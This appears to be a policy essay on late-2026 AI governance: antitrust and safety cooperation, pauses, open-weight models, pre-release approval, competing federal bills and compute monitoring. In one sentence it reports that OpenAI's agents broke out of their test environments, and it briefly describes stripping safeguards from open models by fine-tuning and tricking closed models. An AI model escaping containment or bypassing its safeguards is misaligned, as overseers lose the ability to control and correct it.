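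Much of what the companies say they want to discuss probably doesn't need an antitrust exemption. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists seven kinds of cooperation, including testing one another's models, reporting accidents and setting technical standards. Most of them don't limit what anyone sells. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption, although they kept to models they had already released, perhaps out of legal caution. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller says he thinks the companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

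In October, Daniel Hanley, a longtime legal analyst at the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, and Arnav Rao dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "a ruse" and offered a way to structure safety talks in the meantime (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026). Their case is stronger if companies can already hold most safety talks legally, because the exemption would then be mainly useful for agreeing on speed, where the companies' interests and the public's are most likely to differ. It is also suspicious that Amodei wrote of a narrow waiver while, according to Law360, the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad one.

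"Ruse" is still too strong. A company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages even if they expect to win, so uncertainty can stop a harmless project. *Buist* shows that this fear is reasonable. Felstead proposes exempting only pauses triggered by a specific danger, with a time limit and public review. That exemption would be of little use to a cartel, whose members would want to decide for themselves when to slow down and for how long.

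Antitrust experts mostly want even less than that. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects the views of a politically mixed panel that the Chamber consulted in November. Most of the experts opposed an exemption, but many would welcome guidance or prompt replies to companies' requests for business review letters. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards on the pretext of safety. In the best-known case, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting in 1980 to vote down cheaper plastic conduit. Another thought the companies had already shown that they lacked the incentive to keep AI safe, and wanted binding regulation instead of any exemption.

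### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, a political communication scholar at George Washington University who often critiques technology executives' manifestos, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Dario Amodei should not be the one to do it. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere and agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He also thinks all of Anthropic's proposals benefit the company, because they would make other companies adopt practices it already follows.

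Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the officials regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept those officials because the government requires them to and can impose enormous fines. A company that invites its own inspectors can also ask them to leave. He saw Anthropic advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth of that while working beside Anthropic employees with the same skills will eventually apply for jobs there, and evaluators who earn the same will probably depend on people with money in Anthropic. He expects this to end as it did with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

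Amodei's November essay answers part of this. He now wants a law that requires embedded evaluators at every frontier company, mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license, and government power to block both the training and the release of a dangerous model. This goes well beyond the self-regulation Karpf accused him of wanting. By then Amodei could also cite a White House accord on superintelligence that recommended similar steps. But government inspectors would also be tempted by Anthropic's salaries, and a law modeled on Anthropic's practices would still cost Anthropic less than any other company.

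Hawley is willing to have the government restrain AI companies but refuses to let them restrain one another, which is consistent if his concern is who decides. His bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal would make developers answer to federal officials. Hanley and Rao also look to the government, presenting their arrangement as a stopgap "until real leadership arrives in Washington".

A law would also end the antitrust difficulty, as Felstead notes. So would a court order of the kind Public Citizen and its partners asked for in November, because obeying an order to halt would not be a conspiracy. The companies are being sued in separate cases for allegedly agreeing to slow down and for refusing to stop.

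### Halting by law

FLI has moved from seeking agreement among the labs toward seeking legislation. No lab paused in response to its 2023 call because, as Felstead observes, none could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei's proposals would not satisfy FLI's current demand for a long moratorium on superintelligence or PauseAI's demand for a worldwide halt. In the November essay he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although he adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

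A legal ceiling would hurt incumbents most, because they could no longer stay ahead by building better models. Newcomers could legally catch up if they could raise the money to train a model that many other companies would soon offer too. Customers would have to wait for better models but would probably pay less for existing ones, since several companies would sell much the same product. A ceiling would not replace antitrust enforcement, because the incumbents would keep their customers, data centers and brand names. Anti-concentration activists should still prefer it to a mild limit on the speed of development, which would also let the leaders keep their technical lead.

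The details of a pause could reverse this. Legislators might license existing developers to continue under supervision while forbidding anyone else to start, which would create the moat that the administration complained about. They might also set an end date in advance, so that incumbents could have chips and staff ready to restart as soon as the pause ended.

China is a harder problem for every version of a pause. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A halt in the United States alone would therefore use up that lead within a year, just as a company that stops alone loses its place to a rival. This is one of Amodei's main reasons for not pausing, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

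Lifland and his colleagues also assume a short lead but reach the opposite conclusion. They think making superintelligence safe will take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the lead, so the United States needs a deal with China whatever American companies do. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of a deal was serious. If negotiations failed and China kept racing, they would resume development as slowly as they could without falling behind. So far, the White House has announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

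## Do open weights spread power or spread danger?

A pause on training can't affect models whose weights are already public. The leading American companies mostly sell access to their best models, while other developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights. Anti-concentration activists have often welcomed publication because it weakens the companies that keep their weights private. Catastrophic-risk advocates have often opposed publishing the weights of the most capable models. Members of each movement also disagree with one another, and the dispute became more urgent in 2026, when the capabilities of the best open models came within months of those of the best closed ones.

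### What publication allows, and why nobody can undo it

People who run a downloaded model on their own chips don't have to pay for each use or send data to another company, so a hospital can keep its patients' records on its own machines. Users can also adapt the model with further training, called fine-tuning. But most developers don't release their training data and code, so outsiders can't rebuild the model from scratch. For this reason, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer "open-weight" to "open-source".

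A company that sells access to a model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, scan what customers type and what the model answers, and close suspicious accounts. If it publishes the weights, only the trained refusals remain, and fine-tuning can change them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss the change.

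A developer who finds a flaw in a published model can release a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Licenses also do little to control how people use a model. Meta's license prohibited military use of its open models, but people working for the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway.

The same permanence protects users from being cut off. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide. Neither a company nor a government can switch off a model that people have already downloaded.

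### Openness as a check on monopoly

Mozilla organized the best-known defense of openness in October 2023, as governments prepared for the Bletchley summit. Its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* accepted that people can abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary technology. It called the idea that only tight corporate control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

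The economic argument for open weights is that when one company controls a model, it can raise the price, and customers who have built products on it must pay or start again. If the weights are public, dozens of hosting companies can offer the same model, and customers can easily switch between them. Outside researchers can also examine the model instead of trusting the developer's own tests.

In March 2024 Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, urged the White House and Congress to use "great caution" in regulating the publication of open models. Mozilla made a similar case against California's SB 1047. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them yet.

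By 2026 some of the largest companies in the world were making Mozilla's argument. On July 24 Nvidia, Microsoft and others published a letter opposing "premature restrictions" on open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among its eventual signers, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Mozilla and EleutherAI, the nonprofit that had joined Mozilla against SB 1047. The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), credits open weights with keeping the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands".

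The letter appeared while officials in Washington were debating whether to restrict Chinese open models, especially Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released in mid-July. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that President Xi Jinping had claimed the cause of openness for China a week earlier.

### Why some activists doubt that openness helps

Some of the letter's signers would profit from open models without giving up any power. A customer who gets a model for free still needs chips, which Nvidia sells, or rented computers, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft provide.

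The skeptics among anti-concentration activists had made this point years earlier. In a 2023 preprint quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, wrote that AI depends on costly resources "pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies". The published version, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Widder, Whittaker and Myers West, 2024), concludes that openness alone does not reduce this concentration. Big companies can adopt open projects for their own ends, as many did with open-source software. In an interview the AI Now Institute published about the research, Myers West mentions IBM's billion-dollar investment in an open-source operating system.

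Publishing a model's weights doesn't give people the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. If each parameter takes a byte of memory, the model takes up 2,800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80, so just loading the model would require 35 chips, which would cost $1.4 million at the $40,000 each chip cost when it was new. Few businesses would buy that much hardware for one model, so most would rent it. Smaller open models run on a laptop but are less capable.

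The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman doubt that open models can compete for long while a few companies control the chips and the cloud. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that cloud companies could favor their own models or bundle them with other services. One of their examples is Mozilla's browser, Firefox, whose features turned up in Chrome, Safari and Edge, which all now have more users. They also think a dominant company can use openness to extend its reach. Google made its Android phone system open source and gained from the apps outsiders wrote for it, yet the only serious alternative is still Apple's.

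Open models can still help these activists by limiting the power of companies that sell models, though they do little about companies that sell computing. The House committees found that American companies are adopting Chinese open models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best closed models. Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor used them for customer assistance, programming and inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic can't charge much for work that a free model does well.

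Mozilla's campaigners seem to agree that openness isn't enough, since Mozilla Foundation's *Sign the Petition* also asks for policies to prevent monopolies and give people fair access to AI resources. AI Now wants structural separation, which would make open models more useful because cloud companies would have no models of their own to favor.

Activists who fear the state have a different reason to be cautious about open weights. A company that sells access to its model can refuse to serve a police force or an army, but nobody can stop them from using a model they have downloaded. On the other hand, a government can't force everyone to stop using a downloaded model either.

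### How close are open models to the frontier?

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that most of the capable open models are now Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. The table shows how far the best open models trailed the best closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight models*. The estimate for general ability comes from Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests.

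| Ability | Period | Measured by | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Most of 2025 | AISI | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking | July 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| General | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |

The October figure doesn't mean the gap in hacking skills has widened again, because the two organizations use different tests. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues that any single number hides which abilities the models have and which they lack.

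The lag matters because it is roughly the time defenders get to prepare for abilities that anyone can use without supervision. AISI warns that defenders now have less time, The Decoder reports. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release only five months earlier, so its decision to hold the model back gave the public about five months to prepare.

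### Training on a rival's answers

Some of the Chinese progress comes from distillation, in which a developer can put millions of questions to a stronger model and train its own model to imitate the answers. This costs a fraction of what it would cost to train the same skills from scratch. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by copying an American model in this way. China's commerce ministry rejected the American allegations as baseless and accused the United States of "AI hegemony", according to Caixin Global (2026). The House committees say federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fake accounts and proxy networks to collect the answers.

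Legitimate developers also use distillation, and the July letter defends it as a normal technique. In October Anthropic added technical defenses, including a limit on users' editing of conversation history, but by mid-month the government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation (Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Zhipu was already on the list.

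Anti-concentration activists have reason to want distillation to be legal, since it lets a small company learn from a much larger company's models. They may also notice that companies accused of training on other people's books without permission object when others train on their chatbots' answers. Catastrophic-risk advocates have reason to worry that distillation could let a developer get around a limit on computing power by imitating a model that someone else trained above the limit.

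But distillation also weakens an argument against a pause. Amodei fears that China would catch up if the United States stopped. If the House committees are right that much of China's apparent progress rests on American models, Chinese developers would slow once they had nothing new to copy. They would still have their own researchers and chips, so the American lead would shrink, but perhaps more slowly than Amodei expects.

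### The case against releasing the most capable models

South Korea may have seen an early example of what catastrophic-risk advocates fear. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A closed model might not have prevented the attack, since people also trick closed models into helping them, but a company selling access to the model might have noticed and closed the attacker's account.

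The July letter replies that defenders need capable models too. This argument is good in computer security, where a bank can use the same model to find and fix its weak points. It is weaker in biology. In Anthropic's response to the letter, Amodei argues that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, whereas a vaccination campaign takes years even when it goes well.

Amodei doesn't want to ban open models. He considers them a public good when they lack dangerous abilities, and he points out that criminals would ignore a ban on American businesses using Chinese models. He wants mandatory pre-release safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Fortune (2026) quotes the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, saying that such a requirement would create "a DMV for AI", with models waiting in long queues while China ignored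 the rules.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the question. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that it was the only frontier lab that refused to sign the July letter, although Google and OpenAI also depend on selling access to closed models. OpenAI signed even though Dean Ball, its executive who attacked the "silent consensus", had warned earlier that month that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism".

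Catastrophic-risk groups have taken different approaches to open weights. In September 2023 Holly Elmore, who later led PauseAI's American branch, organized a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office against the company's publication of model weights. Encode and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm sponsored SB 1047, which would have allowed a developer to publish a very large model unless it posed an unreasonable risk. The main demands of PauseAI, the Future of Life Institute and MIRI in 2026 cover open and closed models alike, because these groups want nobody to build the most dangerous systems. A pause would still need some rule about publication, since anyone can improve a published model while its original developer has stopped work.

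MIRI's treaty would partly control even models that are already public. It would monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s, and Kimi K3 needs about 18 H100s even when stored at half a byte per parameter. Inspectors could see most of the machines capable of running it at a useful speed, but not most of those capable of running smaller models.

Other people who worry about safety want more openness. Researchers who study how models work often need the weights, and many have no access to those of closed models. Hedlin thinks the United States should make building safer open models a national priority, because otherwise developers everywhere will build on Chinese ones. Davidson and colleagues' precautions against coups also involve wider access, but they call for sharing the best models with several outside parties, which doesn't require giving them to everyone.

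### The marginal-risk test

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed comparing these claims by marginal risk, the danger an open model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and older software. Under their framework, an analyst names a specific threat, estimates how serious it already is and how well existing defenses work, and then looks for evidence that the open model makes it worse. The analyst also considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states any assumptions.

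Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of cyberattack. With a new closed model available, 60 succeed, because the developer catches most of the misuse. If the developer published the weights, 200 would succeed if defenses stayed the same, but defenders could use the model too and cut that number to 100. The marginal risk of publishing is therefore 40 more successful attacks a year. If the threat were a biological attack and defenders could stop almost none, the marginal risk would be nearly 140.

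Early research often did not compare chatbots with search engines. In a 2023 study, volunteers used an open Meta model with its safeguards removed to look for ways to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, and some found nearly everything they needed. Critics objected that nobody had tested how much the volunteers could have found with a search engine. The RAND Corporation made that comparison a few months later and found that chatbots did not significantly improve people's plans for biological attacks. RAND tested the models of 2023, so its result is weak evidence about those of 2026.

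The test suits anti-concentration activists because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a model. Catastrophic-risk advocates can object that the standard of comparison keeps moving, because analysts compare each new open model with those already in circulation. If every release raises the chance of a disaster by 5% over the previous one, each looks tolerable, but ten releases together raise it by 63%. Analysts could avoid this by comparing every model with the tools available in one fixed year.

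A developer also has to apply the test before it knows how people will use the model. Amodei wants to answer the question by testing models before release, which is sensible for abilities that testers know how to look for. But they may overlook one, and nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public.

### Options between open and closed

A developer could sell access first and publish the weights later. OpenAI tried a version of this in 2019, when it released a small version of GPT-2 in February and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. With a six-month delay, the public would still get models about as current as today's best open ones. Activists who want competition could accept a delay that the developer couldn't extend indefinitely. Catastrophic-risk advocates would get time to find problems, but they would still worry about a release that can't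 be undone.

Another option is to give the weights only to approved researchers. Meta did this with its first Llama model in February 2023, and someone leaked the weights online within about a week. Researchers could instead study the model on a secure computer that the developer or a public body controls. This would mostly satisfy catastrophic-risk advocates. Anti-concentration activists would get independent scrutiny but no competition, because nobody could build a rival product on the model.

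A third approach is to make the model less dangerous before release. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI and AISI removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data. This filtering held up much better than ordinary safety training does against later attempts to teach the model the missing knowledge. Where filtering works, it should please both sides. It would be harder to apply to hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, and it wouldn't stop a model from pursuing goals its users never intended.

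Safety duties that apply only above a certain level of capability probably have the best chance of broad support. The European Union's AI Act already works roughly this way. It spares open models some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk, in which case they have the same safety duties as closed ones. A hospital that adapted a small open model would notice no difference, while developers of the most capable models would have to test them.

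If a model fails, a closed developer could add monitoring and sell access anyway, but a developer of open models couldn't. This matters to anti-concentration activists because the most capable models would then all belong to companies that keep them private. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns that restricting access may favor the large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers. Fair-pricing rules like those in the first draft of SB 1047 would soften the effect on competition, because everyone could at least buy access on the same terms.

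Congress has shown more interest in promoting American open models than in restricting them. A House subcommittee approved the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on September 1, 2026. According to its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), the bill directs the Commerce Department to help people adopt American open models and to report on the risks of Chinese ones. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), from the conservative Manhattan Institute, proposes a legal safe harbor for open weights that would protect developers from some lawsuits. Neither movement would welcome this protection if it left victims with nobody to sue.

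American rules could not make Chinese developers test their models before publishing them. Amodei thinks Beijing might cooperate on preventing AI-designed biological weapons, because they would threaten China too. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, catastrophic-risk advocates would have fewer dangerous releases to worry about, but activists who hope open models will weaken OpenAI and Google would lose most of the best ones.

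## How much power should the state have over AI?

Mandatory testing, a cap on training and a ban on releasing the weights of the riskiest models would all require an agency able to enforce them against some of the world's richest companies. The same agency could keep the best AI for the government, or block companies that criticize the president while approving his friends' models. Catastrophic-risk advocates mostly worry that officials will have too little power to stop a dangerous model in time. Anti-concentration activists also want the state to restrain companies, but many have spent years opposing its use of surveillance and policing software.

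The American government already blocks AI models, though no law was written for that purpose. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the White House's change of mind to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. In early June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department's export order led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer. Officials who use export controls don't have to publish a safety standard, and courts have little power to review their decisions. A new law could therefore limit the government's power as well as extend it.

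### Approval before release

A drug company can't sell a new medicine until it has tested it on animals and then on people, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted the results. The best argument for this system is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. It never went on general sale in the United States because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence.

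The British Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) proposes ways to apply the FDA's methods to foundation models. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) is more cautious and draws lessons from the agency without treating it as a road map. One lesson is that regulators should ask both whether a product is safe and whether it works, as American law has required for drugs since 1962. A hiring program that picked workers no better than chance would fail that test even if nobody could prove that it discriminated. Catastrophic-risk advocates have less use for the test because they fear models that work well.

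The AI Now Institute also values the evidence that drug companies must produce to win approval. Outsiders can study it, and a field of expertise has grown up around it. The institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation?* argues that even without an approval system, similar records would give officials "legal hooks" for prosecuting companies after something goes wrong.

Drugs are easier to judge than general-purpose models. A drug is a fixed substance with a stated use, whereas a chatbot has millions of uses and its developer may alter it every few weeks. AI also has no accepted equivalent of a clinical trial. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that the evaluations and audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework depend on methods that don't exist yet. An agency that had to approve models today would often have to guess, and its decisions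 would probably come to depend on whether the official in charge was cautious or friendly to developers.

The FDA's history also gives critics of regulatory capture plenty to cite. Drug companies' fees pay for about two-thirds of its drug reviews. The examiner who oversaw the approval of OxyContin in 1995 took a job with its maker a few years later. The Ada Lovelace Institute deliberately left the FDA's political economy out of its paper, so the paper barely covers regulatory capture, the problem anti-concentration activists would raise first.

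### Licenses, treaties and a government project

Approval before release would also come too late for some dangers, because they can arise during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments. A licensing agency could set conditions on training and internal use, much as American nuclear regulators license a reactor before anyone loads the fuel. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate wouldn't create such an agency, but it would require officials to recommend certification procedures and licensing requirements based on their test results. MIRI welcomed the bill's 360-day deadline for those recommendations.

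MIRI's proposed treaty would bind governments as well as companies. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. This would make it harder for a government to halt private companies while continuing its own AI development in secret, which is one objection to national regulation. But the record of nuclear inspection suggests that some secret work could still go undetected. In 1992, international inspectors used samples from North Korea to work out that it had produced more plutonium than it admitted. But until the Gulf War, they had missed Iraq's secret weapons program, including work at a site they visited regularly, because they inspected only what Iraq had declared.

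Government-run development would end the commercial race but give the state a monopoly. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AI program modeled on the Manhattan Project. That project is a poor example of democratic control, since Vice President Harry Truman learned its details only after he became president. Congress later made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Critics complained for years that it neglected safety, and Congress split it up in 1974. A government laboratory racing to build superintelligence would have the same conflict, and few outsiders would have the security clearance to see whether it was neglecting safety.

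### The three bills of late 2026

Both movements have agreed on minimum requirements for federal law. In a September 16 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for government-set safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The signers included the Future of Life Institute, Encode and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, alongside Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and Common Cause.

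By early December Congress had three serious AI proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
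| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who examines the models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Approval of each advanced model | Government-set safety standards |
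| Power over the pace of development | None | None | Limits on the growth of capabilities |

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small Commerce Department office that tests AI, could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a set level of human oversight. In practice, it could forbid fully automated AI research. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would also impose civil penalties. The bill's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months.

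The SAFE AI Act would meet every demand in the September letter. The revised FRONTIER Act would not, because it lacks binding standards. MONITOR is harder to judge against the letter, because approval is a strong power but private organizations would do the checking. Schiff had written in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that he wanted "truly independent monitors" inside the companies.

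The earlier FRONTIER Act, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, had other supporters, including Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told Fathom's readers that what will work is "a competitive market of independent verifiers". The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-friendly think tank, liked the flexibility of licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. But competition could do harm if companies shop for the most agreeable verifier, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. As a safeguard, the July version would revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected.

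### Who could block a model, and on what grounds?

Under the July version of FRONTIER, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. A company that ignored a final order could owe $10 million a day, or $900 million over the full 90 days.

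These limits protect companies from a vindictive official better than export controls do, and they also narrow the power. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a catastrophic risk means that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, through a weapon, a crime the model commits without supervision, or the model escaping control. Mass layoffs and monopolies don't count, and neither does the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since it wouldn't happen in a single incident.

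The bill's test for adequate protection is stranger, since a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that would bring $200 billion of benefits and had a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm would pass, because its expected harm is $100 billion. The FDA also weighs benefits against risks, but the patient who takes a drug usually gets both. With an AI model, investors and customers would get most of the benefit, while people who had never used it would share the risk. Officials could raise the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so models that became dangerous with less compute would stay outside the law.

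Anthropic has circulated its own draft, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, would override some state laws, and lets companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and arguably makes a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. That fits a pattern Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described in April, when she said OpenAI sounded as if it wanted oversight but had lobbied for an administration that opposed it (AI Now Institute's *Related Press*).

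The choice of the Commerce Department should bother both movements. Its main job is to promote American business, so it would have a milder version of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict between promoting and regulating an industry, and its secretary serves at the president's pleasure. A commission with fixed terms is the traditional remedy, but President Trump fired the Federal Trade Commission's two Democratic members in March 2025, so fixed terms offer less protection than they appear to. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* also argues that the July bill does little to set up the office that would enforce it. Meanwhile, the administration is acting without Congress. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

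### Military AI and the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

The July version of FRONTIER excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Anti-concentration activists would find this exclusion the hardest part of the bill to accept, because some of the AI uses they fear most are by the government.

In a 2024 paper, AI Now's Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West and Signal's Meredith Whittaker argued that concern about AI-designed biological and nuclear weapons had distracted policymakers from armies' existing uses of AI, such as surveillance and choosing targets. Developers train commercial models on personal information that they can't reliably remove, so any army with the model could use it to find people. An enemy might also corrupt a model by planting false data where its developer will collect it. The paper recommends keeping military systems separate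 from commercial models. It also criticizes compute thresholds because even a small targeting system can be deadly.

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use, but that a private company should not decide how the military operates. Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand. On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

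Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

The Pentagon's argument is respectable, because voters can replace a president but not Dario Amodei, and a company with a veto over the armed forces would be a striking concentration of power. However, "any lawful purpose" covers a great deal because surveillance law is old. For instance, American agencies can buy people's location data from brokers, but would need a warrant to demand it from a phone company. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that privacy should not depend on the decisions of a few powerful people at a company or in government. Congress could write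 both of Anthropic's restrictions into law, which would bind every supplier.

Catastrophic-risk advocates have their own reasons to support such a law. A government that punishes cautious suppliers will end up buying from less cautious ones, and a ban on fully autonomous weapons would make an AI-enabled coup harder.

### What would inspectors see?

Enforcing limits on compute requires monitoring computers. A developer performing 10^26 operations in 90 days would need about 39,000 H100 chips running at a third of their full speed. Officials can find sites that big from electricity use and construction permits without learning anything about private citizens, although a company could try to split the work among smaller sites. MIRI's cutoff of 16 chips would cover clusters that cost about $640,000 new, which many university departments and hospitals could own.

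The objection grows stronger as chips get cheaper. American banks have reported cash transactions above $10,000 to the government since the early 1970s. Congress never adjusted the figure for inflation, so a rule that first applied to sums worth more than $70,000 in today's money now applies to people buying used cars. A fixed compute limit would likewise spread from companies to small laboratories and eventually to hobbyists.

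The scope of an inspection matters as much as its target. Counting chips reveals little, but checking whether a cluster is training a forbidden model might expose a hospital's patient records or a newspaper's sources. If cloud companies did the checking, Amazon and Microsoft would be monitoring their customers on the government's behalf. Some engineers want to build the checks into the chips, so that a chip could confirm its location or refuse certain work. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while giving the police a way to decrypt them. Within a year the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could get around the police access, and the plan collapsed.

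A cutoff in the tens of thousands of chips would make this problem small, at least until better training methods forced officials to lower the cutoff. A very low cutoff protects better against loss of control but requires far more surveillance, a tradeoff that engineering cannot entirely remove.

*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a more modest mechanism, under which developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. This would require no monitoring of customers, but officials could pressure a company to use the switch.

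### Resilience instead of control

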